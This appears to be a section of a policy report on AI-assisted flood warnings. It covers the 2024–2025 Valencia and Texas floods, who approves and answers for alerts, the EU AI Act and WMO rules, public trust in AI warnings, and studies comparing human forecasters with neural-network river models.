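Regional officials had been in an emergency coordination meeting since 17:00. They sent an alert to mobile phones at 20:11, 88 minutes after the last of those emails, when water was already running through towns downstream. In it, they told people to avoid travelling in the province. In 2025 the judge investigating the deaths found that the alert had come too late and its content was wrong. The judge also held that the regional government was responsible for protecting the population and had the information it needed.

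The delay therefore came mainly between the arrival of the information and the decision to warn the public. Passing on the river readings may also have taken too long, since an email is easy to miss and nobody phoned or checked the live data in time to change the outcome. The weather forecast came early enough for people to act on it, as the university showed.

### Texas, July 2025

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose rapidly in Kerr County, Texas, where many people were staying at summer camps and holiday parks. The floods that weekend killed more than 130 people in the state, most of them in Kerr County.

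The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July and a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m. the next day. It upgraded the warning to a flash flood emergency, its most severe flood alert, at 4:03 a.m. The head of the state's emergency management agency said the forecasts had not predicted the amount of rain that fell there. But forecasters had issued the first warning about three hours before the worst of the flooding in many places.

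The local response was slower. In a radio recording from 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked for an alert through CodeRED, the county's system for sending messages to residents' phones. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents received the message only hours later. At a legislative hearing on 31 July, the county's emergency management coordinator testified about being ill and asleep during the night. The sheriff and the county's chief elected official said they too had been asleep when the flooding began.

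In Texas, most of the avoidable delay came after the official warning, when local officials had to pass it on. Issuing the warning and relaying it both depended on human judgement. Weather service forecasters were awake, trained and authorised to warn, and did so as part of their normal routine. The county's message needed a supervisor's approval and depended on officials who were asleep.

### What the disasters show about approval

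The two cases are strong evidence that an approval step can fail when people most need a warning. In Valencia, officials met for hours without sending the message, and in Kerr County a request for one waited for permission. Tran and colleagues see a wider pattern, citing an analysis of six of this century's deadliest and costliest weather disasters in which forecasts were adequate or fairly good but the communication of warnings and the response to them failed. In the German and Belgian floods of 2021, authorities issued warnings, but many residents didn't receive them in time.

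Neither case tested whether letting software send the messages would have worked better. In Valencia, an automatic alert tied to a flow of 200 cubic metres per second would have gone out around midday, but the water then fell for several hours. Some residents might have stayed on upper floors and survived, while others might have decided by late afternoon that it was a false alarm and gone down to move their cars. In Texas, phones automatically received the weather service's warnings once forecasters had issued them, but those warnings still didn't reach or wake everyone. Patchy mobile coverage and silenced phones would have been a problem for another message too.

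Disasters are also a biased sample of officers' decisions, because nobody holds an inquiry when an officer correctly cancels a false alarm or warns a campsite the model missed. To find out whether human approval helps on balance, a service has to count these successes too, or run experiments in which forecasters make decisions with and without AI guidance.

A service that requires human approval can still limit the damage when the approval step fails. The most important choice is what the software does when nobody answers. It can hold the alert until someone approves it, or send it unless someone cancels it within, say, five minutes. In the worked example, holding a true alert loses €450,000 and sending a false one costs €50,000, so the software should send the alert if nobody answers. Evacuating the hospital costs €300,000 and avoids a loss of €500,000, so an unnecessary evacuation wastes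 €300,000, while a missed one loses a net €200,000. The software should therefore hold the evacuation alert while it phones a second person.

The service should also decide in advance who may act when a supervisor is asleep or out of reach. A dispatcher could have standing permission to relay any flash flood emergency from the weather service without asking. A person would still have given that approval, but before the emergency, with time to consider the wording, the threshold and the risk of a false alarm.

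## Who may issue a warning and who answers for it

A "human-in-the-loop requirement" for flood warnings can mean a law that allows only a named authority to issue them, a law that requires people to oversee certain AI systems, or a warning service's own policy that an officer must approve each warning. The two kinds of law do not normally require a person to approve every message. The laws discussed here mostly establish whose warning is official and what the people supervising the software must be able to do.

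### Whose warning is official

Japan has one of the stricter laws. Article 23 of its Meteorological Service Act bars anyone except the Japan Meteorological Agency from issuing flood warnings, apart from exceptions set by cabinet order. A company that sent its own flood warnings could break this law even if an expert had approved every message. But the article doesn't stop the agency from automating its own warnings. The agency automatically sends warnings of earthquake shaking, which the article also covers, because people have only seconds to act.

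Section 313 of Title 15 of the US Code puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of weather forecasting, storm warnings and flood signals, and the National Weather Service does this work. Private companies can still sell their own warnings. The section doesn't mention a forecaster approving each warning, so that step comes from the service's own procedures. The supervisor's approval that delayed the message in Kerr County was likewise a matter of local procedure.

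White and colleagues describe SEPA as Scotland's national authority for flood forecasting and warning. SEPA's warnings are therefore the official ones, whether an officer or a program sends them. White and colleagues' advice that SEPA keep human oversight in its AI pilots is a policy recommendation.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, has recently strengthened its rules on official warnings. Its members must designate official warning providers with clearly defined responsibilities (WMO, 2026). The aim, according to a WMO conference document, is a "single official and authoritative voice", without unnecessary conflict with national laws. A country can still designate one body for floods and another for storms. An international register gives each designated body a unique identifier, so recipients can check where an alert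 came from. A warning's official status therefore depends on which organisation issues it, whether a hydrologist wrote it or software generated it.

According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, a page on its current work, human experts "remain responsible for evaluating AI outputs", interpreting uncertainty and considering local vulnerabilities. WMO doesn't specify whether this means checking every forecast during a storm, or testing a model thoroughly before the flood season and supervising it afterwards. Its better-known slogan, that AI should complement and not replace, refers to existing forecasting methods and infrastructure in *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), though it is easy to misread as a promise about staff.

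### Forecasts from companies

Older guidelines for commercial forecasters, reprinted by the publisher Tudor Rose, are broader than Japan's law. They advise companies not to publish warnings or forecasts that bear on public safety unless the country concerned has authorised them. Anything companies do publish should be consistent with the official warnings.

The inclusion of forecasts matters for a service like Google's, which sends flood alerts directly to phones. A company can call its message a forecast, but a resident who reads that the river will pass its danger level may well treat it as a warning. If the official service has decided to wait, the resident has conflicting signals and no easy way to choose between them.

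Google's forecasts can also reach the public through the national service, which can compare them with its own and still issues any warnings itself. WMO has run a pilot study of AI river forecasting with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam to learn how these methods could complement national forecasting. When Google alerts the public directly, its forecast does not go through that comparison, so the company and the national service need to agree beforehand what to do if their forecasts differ.

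### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight that might apply to a flood service. Its Article 14 covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely
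- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires human approval of each output only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Generally, nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The legislators chose not to extend this rule to all high-risk systems, so automatic warnings overseen by a human supervisor seem compatible with the Act.

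Nobody can reverse a warning, however, once thousands of phones have received it. A supervisor can send a correction or stop the next message, but some residents may already be on the road. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's autonomy. A regulator could argue that an irreversible step therefore needs a short delay or an approval, but the text doesn't settle whether it does.

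### Whether a flood system is high-risk

A flood system can become high-risk through a list in the Act's Annex III. The list is exhaustive and has no entry for flood forecasting or public warnings. Two entries come close. One covers the safety components of certain infrastructure, including road traffic and water supply, and the other covers AI for dispatching emergency services or deciding which calls come first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains several examples that help to place a flood service:

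| AI system | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General forecasting of floods and other disasters | Outside the emergency services entry | It doesn't decide when or where to send responders |
| Interpreting flood risk to help place crews or flood defences in advance | On the list, but exempt | The task is preparatory, and analysts and a commander confirm the result |
| Predicting a wildfire and recommending where to send staff | High-risk | It has a decisive role in dispatch, although staff make the decision |
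| Linking live water levels to lock management for road traffic | High-risk | It protects road infrastructure |
| Predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk | It is a safety component in water supply |

The last two count as high-risk only if the operator is on a member state's list of critical entities.

An LSTM that only predicts river levels is therefore very likely outside the list. A system that warns residents is probably outside it too, since telling people to move their cars isn't dispatching an emergency service. But the Commission's examples for emergency services don't include a public flood warning, and some designs are harder to classify.

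If a system warns residents and also sends the fire station a recommended number of crews for each street, the second message looks much like the wildfire example. The service can't avoid the rules by splitting the software into forecasting and dispatch parts, because the European Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output influences the decision. The Commission also suggests that "emergency first response services" may include disaster forecasting centres and organisations that carry out evacuations. An AI alert that determines when an evacuation team sets out could therefore be high-risk, even if its designers thought of it as a warning.

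The exempt flood example differs only slightly from the high-risk wildfire example. People make the final decision in both, but the flood software prepares information before a probable emergency, while the wildfire software recommends or triggers a particular allocation of staff. A flood tool could gradually move from exempt to high-risk as its developers replace a risk map with a ranked list of places, and then with a suggested crew for each place.

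Having an officer approve everything doesn't by itself exempt a service from the high-risk rules. The European Commission states that a system's classification depends on its purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The officer's role can help show that the software does only preparatory work, but the work must actually be preparatory.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds further uncertainty. It defines a safety component partly by whether its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A flood warning system would still have to be part of the infrastructure named in Annex III, even though its purpose seems to fit that definition. The definition matters more for software that decides when to close road barriers, an idea raised in the DelugeAI workshop. The test in the Commission's draft guidelines from May is whether a component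 directly protects the infrastructure itself, and a barrier mainly protects drivers. Under the amended law, however, software also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A critical road operator in the EU that wants to use such software should therefore plan for the high-risk rules unless the final guidelines exclude it.

According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, those guidelines won't be law, but regulators will use them as a starting point. The company also reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

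### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates

A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, on the legal blog datalawgy. An agency that started using a dispatch system in mid-2027 could therefore wait until August 2030, but it would lose the extra time if it redesigned the system in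 2028. It isn't obvious whether retraining a river model on the latest floods would count as a significant change, so an agency should ask its regulator before relying on the exemption.

Two other duties apply to systems that aren't high-risk. Under the amended Article 4, organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Article 50 generally requires organisations to disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A flood bulletin drafted by a language model would probably need no label if an officer reviewed it, but would need one if it went out automatically. The disclosure rule gives services a reason to have a person review each message, but it doesn't forbid automatic ones.

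The Act regulates AI rather than automation in general. France's automatic Vigicrues Flash alerts probably fall outside it, because the system doesn't use machine learning. The Act does cover an LSTM when an officer checks every forecast, but most of the high-risk duties don't apply. The Act doesn't apply to SEPA's work in Scotland, which is outside the EU.

### Does accountability require approval?

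Many people feel that accountability requires a person to approve every warning, even where the law does not. When a late or needless warning leads to deaths or financial losses, somebody has to explain the decision and face the legal or political consequences. A river model can't appear before an inquiry or resign, and it has no reputation to protect.

But the argument only shows that someone must be answerable, and an organisation can fill that role. The French environment ministry answers for alerts that no officer has seen, because it chose the model, the thresholds and the rivers. The judge in the Valencia case held the regional government responsible for protecting the population. The WMO speech *AI in Disaster Resilience* attributes public trust in official warnings partly to institutions that "remain accountable to the communities they serve". An institution has that duty whether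 or not an officer approved a particular message.

When responsibility rests with an organisation, everyone involved can blame someone else for a missed flood. The agency can blame the supplier's model, the supplier can blame the rainfall forecast, and the duty officer can point out that someone else set the threshold. Each may be partly right, and nobody has a strong reason to fix the problem. An agency can reduce this risk by naming the person who accepted the model for a river, the person who set the threshold, and the person who may suspend the system on a given night. The first two can take weeks to decide and can consult the people affected. They have more control over how the service performs than someone who approves a message in two minutes.

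The case for having a person approve each warning is stronger when the warning leads to serious harm or uses legal power over people. Evacuating a hospital can endanger patients, and a compulsory evacuation order removes people from their homes. Someone should weigh the circumstances of the particular hospital or street, including facts that nobody foresaw when setting the threshold. The people affected can also reasonably expect a reason specific to them, beyond the fact that a predicted water level exceeded the threshold. An alert that prompts a mayor to check a bridge needs much less justification, and approving its trigger rule in advance should be enough.

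Individual approval might also make officers more careful, since their names are on the warnings, or it could make them defensive, as Pagano and colleagues found with forecasters who feared blame. An officer will tend to approve every warning if inquiries punish missed floods but ignore false alarms, and may hold back a warning that people need if newspapers mock false alarms.

### Blame without control

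A more serious objection is that approval can leave an officer with the blame but no real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose a storm triggers 60 alerts in an hour and one officer is on duty. A proper check takes six minutes, so the officer can check only ten of them in that time. The other 50 are either delayed or approved without a proper check. If one of those approved alerts is badly wrong, the inquiry will find the officer's name on it, although the main cause was the agency's decision to give one person more alerts than anyone could check.

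The officer in this example may also have no good grounds to disagree with the model. If the screen shows only the model's forecast and a button, refusing the alert means trusting a hunch over a system the agency has officially accepted. If the decision turns out to be wrong, an officer who overruled the model has to defend it alone, while one who followed the model can say that everyone would have done the same.

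An agency should therefore check whether its officers could realistically refuse an alert. They need enough time, some information that the software doesn't have, and permission to refuse without asking a superior. They also need to know that the agency will support them if a reasonable refusal turns out badly. Without these conditions, approval adds delay and does little for accountability. The agency could then hire more staff, or send the less disruptive alerts automatically and leave the officer to review the ten that would close a road or empty a building.

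The objection doesn't apply to human approval in general. An officer with 13 hours' notice, a phone line to the dam and the power to say no has control over the decision and can fairly answer for the result. Article 26 of the AI Act likewise requires that overseers have authority and support, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Agencies also have little research to help them decide how much time or information is enough. Tiggeloven and colleagues identify a lack of studies that could guide safeguards such as human oversight in AI warning systems.

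### What to record for each warning

Nobody can answer properly for a warning without knowing what happened. For each one, the service should record:

- what the software recommended and when, with the model version and threshold in use
- the rainfall forecast, gauge readings and other inputs at that moment
- any edit to the forecast, with the original and the reason
- who was on duty, who had authority to decide, and what their screens showed
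- when the alert arrived, when someone opened it and when they made a decision
- the decision and a short reason for it
- the final message, the area it covered, and when it reached people's phones
- what the river did afterwards, and what damage it caused

Recording separately when an alert arrives, is opened and is approved shows where delays occur. If an alert arrives at 02:10 and an officer opens it at 02:24 and approves it at 02:25, most of the delay happened before the review began. The agency should look at how it wakes its staff and whether the officer could have checked anything useful in one minute.

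The service needs the same record for alerts that an officer cancelled or never answered, and a shorter one for floods that produced no alert. Otherwise it will know far more about its false alarms than about its misses.

Part of this record may already exist. WMO recommends that official providers send warnings in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format. Each message includes the sender, time and area, and the urgency, severity and certainty of the threat. An optional field names the operator or device that produced the alert, which a service could use to show which warnings went out automatically. But the format covers only the messages that a service sends, so alerts cancelled before sending need a separate log.

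The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for floods, because inquiries and lawsuits can last for years. A service should keep its records at least until the deadline for legal claims has passed. It should keep records of major floods permanently, because another flood that large may not occur for decades.

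Keeping the record mustn't delay the warning. Software can save the times, inputs and model version automatically. The officer should only have to add a one-line reason, and should be able to do that after the warning has gone out.

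## Whether the public trusts a warning that comes from AI

Residents deciding whether to leave home have only the warning message and their opinion of whoever sent it, so an approval log doesn't help them. Participants in the DelugeAI workshop linked human expertise to public trust, but that could mean trust in the forecasting method or in the body that issues the warning. Neither kind of trust guarantees that people will act. A resident who doubts AI may still leave because the fire service sent the message. Others may stay behind with an elderly parent even though they trust the fire service.

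Giuliano Di Baldassarre, a hydrologist quoted in Uppsala University's *Researchers want to change the way we warn about natural disasters* (2026), says that "a warning that fails to lead to action is a failure". Most research measures trust or intentions rather than action, because questioning people online is much easier than finding out what they did in a flood.

### Trust in the method

The largest survey comes from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes how over 6,000 UK adults rated physics-based forecasts and possible future AI forecasts. *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* also gives the share who answered "don't know" about accuracy.

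| Response | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident using them for decisions | about 80% | about 40% |
| Consider them accurate | about 78% | about 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are | under 1% | about 20% |

Confidence was similar for everyday and high-stakes decisions, so people's doubts about AI don't seem to be limited to emergencies. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* reports somewhat higher confidence, at 87.7 and 49.4 per cent, but the gap is about the same.

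Edward Pope, who led the research, attributes the gap to "rational scepticism", as people have decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones. The "don't know" answers partly support this. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56 per cent considered AI forecasts accurate, compared with 79 per cent for physics-based ones, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 23. If Pope is right, the remaining gap should shrink as people use AI forecasts. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey.

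In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a December poll of 1,100 US adults, 28 per cent considered human meteorologists more reliable and 5 per cent chose "algorithms". A further 45 per cent considered them equally accurate, and 22 per cent weren't sure. These answers are hard to interpret because human meteorologists use algorithms, and physics-based weather models are algorithms too. Of the people who used weather apps, 91 per cent rated them very or somewhat accurate. Many of these apps show automated forecasts.

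In the same poll, 69 per cent of respondents considered the National Weather Service trustworthy or very trustworthy, and only 3 per cent considered it untrustworthy. An official flood warning from the agency would start with that trust, whatever model produced the forecast.

### When the government and an AI disagree

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with a total of 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Agreement between the two sources increased participants' trust and their intention to protect themselves. When the warnings conflicted, participants tended to follow the one with the higher alert level, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

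A government differs from an AI system in its legal powers, emergency staff and reputation as well as its forecasting method, so the first result doesn't show that people would trust a government warning less if AI had helped to produce it.

The result for conflicting warnings matters more to a flood service. If a company's AI sends a severe alert while the national service issues a mild one, many residents may act on the company's alert. They may be right to, but the national service then loses some control over who evacuates and when.

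People's preference for the more serious warning may not protect them from a false all-clear, because someone who believes the official warning has ended doesn't think they are choosing between two warnings. During a tsunami alert in July 2025, the chatbot Grok wrongly told people that the alerts had been cancelled, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025).

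### Does a human in the loop raise trust?

None of these studies varied whether a person had approved the warning, so they don't show whether approval makes people trust it more. A real service would usually send an AI-assisted warning under its own name, so a useful study would compare two official warnings based on the same AI forecast, one approved by an officer and one sent automatically.

The study closest to that arrangement, Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises*, surveyed the public and communication professionals in the US and UK. It found that people trusted crisis messages more when the sender clearly disclosed the use of AI, especially if the message highlighted human oversight. The survey measured trust, not whether people acted on the messages.

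A larger experiment found nearly the opposite effect of disclosure. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions:

- no mention of AI
- a statement that the CDC had not used AI
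- a label saying that AI had edited the post
- a label saying that AI had generated the post
- no label at first, then a disclosure after all four posts that AI had generated them

As far as the researchers knew, AI had not generated any of the posts, so the labels were the only difference. People who saw an AI label from the start found the posts less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information. Late disclosure did more damage to trust in the CDC and made it seem less transparent. According to the abstract, early disclosure preserved the CDC's credibility, but according to the introduction, it did some harm to that credibility too.

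These were calm posts about subjects such as melanoma and hearing loss, so a flood warning might hold people's attention better. But a similar loss of information could be serious if residents forgot which road to avoid.

The two results may differ because of what people think "AI" means. Altay and Gilardi, whose research Long and colleagues discuss, found that most people took an AI label to mean the work was fully automated. The loss of trust disappeared when people were told that AI had only a limited role, such as helping with a draft. Highlighting human oversight, as in Cheng's study, may correct the same assumption.

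The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that mentioning a person's role can limit the loss of trust caused by an AI label. It doesn't show that human approval makes people trust an official warning more. It also concerns what people are told about the review, not how good the review is. Residents would see the same reassuring sentence whether the officer had spent 20 minutes on the forecast or approved 60 alerts in an hour.

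People can also trust AI too much. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes experiments in which people let robots sway their simulated life-or-death decisions. The robots' advice was random, and the researchers had told participants it could be wrong. People who express doubts about AI in a survey may still follow it under pressure.

### False alarms and later compliance

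Human review could also protect trust indirectly, if officers cancel false alarms that would have led people to ignore warnings. How much this helps depends on how strongly people react to false alarms.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested reactions to such alarms in an online game. The participants, who were from the UK, were paid according to their decisions. In each of ten seasons, they received 500 points and a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if that chance was 60 per cent or more. They then stated how much they would pay for protection.

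For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third received forecasts prone to misses. Under the probabilities set by the design, about 57 per cent of the second group's warnings would be false, compared with 28 per cent of the first group's. In the tenth season, every group received accurate forecasts.

Players accustomed to false alarms offered less for protection after a warning, but this effect was small compared with that of the forecast probability, and they still offered more when the stated risk was higher. Players accustomed to misses offered more whether or not they received a warning. After a warning, the probability affected their offers less.

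An earlier calculation raised a town's warning threshold from 10 to 37 per cent by assuming that people comply exactly as often as warnings prove correct. The game suggests that compliance depends less on accuracy than this, so a service shouldn't raise its threshold so far without local evidence. However, giving up points in a game is much easier than moving furniture upstairs, so people may respond differently to real warnings.

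Evidence from real warnings is mixed. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to shelter from tornadoes, but other studies of tornadoes and hurricanes found no clear effect. Many of these studies relied on people's own accounts, and places with more false alarms may differ in other ways.

False alarms from AI might also reduce trust more than false alarms from people. Researchers outlined a test of this at a 2025 conference. Each of 420 participants would see a hurricane alert from either AI or a human, with either the correct shelter address or a wrong one. The researchers expected AI mistakes to damage trust more, but the outline contains no results.

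### From intention to evacuation

None of the online studies followed participants into a real flood, so a service can't convert their answers into an evacuation rate. Someone who sincerely intends to leave may stay because the car won't start or the neighbours aren't leaving. An experiment can still show which of two messages people prefer, but that preference may not hold in a real emergency.

*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, a field experiment during real weather events, compared standard warnings, which describe only the weather, with warnings that also describe its likely impacts. The added information did not lead more people to change their behaviour. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event, which suggests that fear of an imminent threat matters. Dublin hopes to get 13 to 21 hours' notice from AI, so people there may need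 a reminder closer to the flood.

The Met Office also surveyed people after a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026. In the area affected, 96 per cent of people knew about the warning, and 97 per cent of those, or about 93 per cent of everyone there, said they had acted on it. A flood service shouldn't expect a similar figure, because leaving home is harder than drinking more water. The Met Office has long used some machine learning alongside other forecasting methods, so people can evidently act on an official warning from a service that uses AI, even if many would hesitate over an "AI forecast" in a survey.

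Trust in the authorities is linked to how people respond to hazards, but more trust does not always go with safer behaviour. According to the review *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, people in Germany and the UK who distrusted the authorities were more likely to delay evacuation in floods. In Wenchuan in China and in Jordan, however, people with more trust in government made fewer preparations, apparently because they felt safer. These are correlations, but they suggest that a warning service should tell people what they still have to do for themselves.

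### Local volunteers and Google's flood alerts

The best evidence on whether people act on AI warnings comes from Bihar, a state in northern India. Google sends flood alerts to Android phones there, but only about one in five people used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. To address this, Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a trial, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, in which local people would pass on the alerts.

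The trial covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each serve two to five villages. A computer randomly assigned 160 to have trained volunteers, who relay alerts by loudspeaker, phone, text message and home visits. The other 159 have only the phone alerts. Both groups depend on the same Google forecasts, so the trial tests the volunteers, not the AI.

IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives early results for two flood seasons. Each figure compares households in areas with volunteers to households in areas without them.

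| Outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts received per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water arrived | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentages are relative. If 30 per cent of households without volunteers trusted the alerts completely, a 91 per cent increase would bring the figure to about 57 per cent.

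The trial also measured whether households acted. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8 per cent more likely to take protective action before a flood than those without. IDinsight, which collected the 2023 data, reports that households in areas with volunteers spent about 36 per cent less on treating illness. These early results depend largely on what households told surveyors, and the registry still listed the trial as ongoing in September 2025.

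The volunteers may have raised trust because people knew them, or because their alerts were more frequent and arrived in time. The trial can't separate these explanations. But the volunteers only delivered the alerts and did not approve the forecasts, so a person can make an AI warning more useful without deciding whether to issue it. An agency with money for one more salary might do more good by paying people to knock on doors than by adding a second reviewer, especially where few people have smartphones.

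### What to tell the public

Before the flood season, the service should explain its use of AI on its website and at public meetings, so that residents don't first learn of it after a warning has gone wrong. The Met Office already has a public page about its use of AI alongside physics-based models and expert knowledge. The alert itself should begin with the official sender, the place, the time and what to do. Any AI label required by law or the service's own policy can come after the instructions.

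The explanation should say what the software does and what people do. It could read, "AI helps us forecast the river. A duty officer decides whether to send a warning." If the alert is automatic, the second sentence might be "Software sends the first alert so that it reaches you sooner." A service that promises human review but doesn't provide it risks much greater damage if the public finds out later.

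Residents also need evidence that the warnings work on their river. A service could report that it sent 12 warnings in five years, that floods followed eight of them, and that two other floods came without a warning. Stating the probability in each warning would help, since players in the forecasting game kept responding to probabilities even after many false alarms. The service should tell people where to check whether a warning is still in force, in case a chatbot or a company's alert contradicts it.

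A service could test its wording locally during minor floods, because general studies can't show which wording is best for a particular town. It could send alerts that differ only in the line about AI and human review, then ask residents what they remembered, what they did and when.

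## Testing whether forecasters improve river forecasts

A river forecast is easier to judge than the public's response to a warning, because a gauge records what the river did. An agency can score the same forecast with and without its forecasters' work and see which version was closer to the gauge record. Most of the evidence so far comes from forecasters using process-based models.

### Official forecasts in California and Nevada

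*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with official forecasts from the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters run process-based models and adjust them by hand. The forecasts covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with lead times of 1 to 96 hours.

Many earlier studies compared machine learning with a process-based model rerun on past weather, with no forecaster involved and often without the local detail of the live version. Some scored only daily values. These tests are easier than a comparison with the forecasts an agency actually issues, so a machine learning model that does well in them might still be less accurate than those forecasts.

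In California and Nevada, the official forecasts did better overall than the machine-learning models, both at predicting the river and at flagging floods. According to Eos, the models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy quickly declined at longer ones. That makes sense if the models use recent gauge readings, because the latest reading is close to the right answer for an hour ahead but much less helpful for two days ahead.

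The official forecasts still performed better when the researchers gave the machine-learning models observed weather for the forecast period, which no live service could have. The forecasters had to use weather forecasts, which were biased. Tran and colleagues conclude that expertise kept the official forecasts reliable despite the poor rainfall inputs, because forecasters can recognise a model's errors and allow for bad data.

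This is a strong result for the official system, but the forecaster is only one part of it. The centre also has locally calibrated models, and its forecasters can find out about planned dam releases, which matter on many Californian rivers. If the machine-learning models lacked that information, some of the official forecasts' advantage came from better data, which an agency could also give to an AI model. The researchers call human expertise "irreplaceable", but they can't establish that by comparing two whole systems.

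### A neural network that overtakes the forecasters

McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, when they compared official flood forecasts from the US National Weather Service with those from their own neural network. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours after issuing a forecast, and the network was significantly better after that. In a 2024 draft, McEachran and colleagues reported that the network became more accurate at 18 hours, and explained that the forecasters and the network had used the same imperfect rainfall forecast.

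Forecasters usually adjust a model until it matches the gauge, so their early lead is to be expected. The adjustment helps most while the water already in the river determines its level. Later, the forecast depends more on how the catchment handles new rain, and, as Hartman warned, a correction that fitted this morning's reading may no longer help.

A service could publish the forecaster's figures for the first 18 hours and the network's afterwards, but the two sets may not match at the changeover. If the forecaster's figure is 4.0 m at hour 18 and the network's is 4.6 m at hour 19, the published forecast would show residents a sudden rise that neither had predicted. Having the forecaster work with the network's output from the start would be better. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) gives this as the team's next goal.

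The network's design helps explain why it performs well at longer lead times. The part that estimates the state of the catchment contains a fast, a medium and a slow LSTM. The fast one processes every time step. The other two sample the record less often, so they can follow changes over weeks or months, such as soil getting wetter or a snowpack growing.

*Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on 14 river basins in the Midwest. The network used six months of rain, temperature and flow data in six-hour steps to predict the next seven days. The test period generally ran from 2012 to 2019. The scores below are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, where 1 is perfect.

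| Model | Uses recent river flow | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based model, with no forecaster | No | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Standard LSTM | No | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| LSTM with recent flow | Yes | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Three-speed network | Yes | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The gap between the first and last rows is partly due to differences in information, since adding recent flow data alone raised the LSTM's mean score from 0.62 to 0.73. The researchers also averaged the LSTM's score over its seven-day forecasts but gave the process-based model one overall score, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

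Four basins account for much of the gap. The process-based model scored between 0.13 and 0.24 on them, while the network scored between 0.77 and 0.89. On the other ten, the process-based model averaged 0.68 and the network 0.76. A forecaster who used the process-based model every day would soon notice it failing on those four rivers and would correct it or stop trusting it there. The network's large lead over the unadjusted model is therefore poor evidence that it would outperform forecasters who adjust that model.

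The University of Minnesota's press release describes the hybrid approach as more accurate than the methods now used across the United States, but does not mention that the forecasters did better in the first 12 to 18 hours. Those are the only hours that matter on a small river that peaks ten hours after the rain.

### Why the two results differ

The studies disagree most about the later part of the forecast.

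| | Tran and colleagues | McEachran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecasts | California and Nevada, 50 locations | National Weather Service flood forecasts |
| Future rainfall given to the AI | Observed, in at least one version of the test | The same imperfect forecast the forecaster used |
| When the AI did better | Very short lead times | After the first 12–18 hours |
| When forecasters did better | Most lead times up to 96 hours | The first 12–18 hours |

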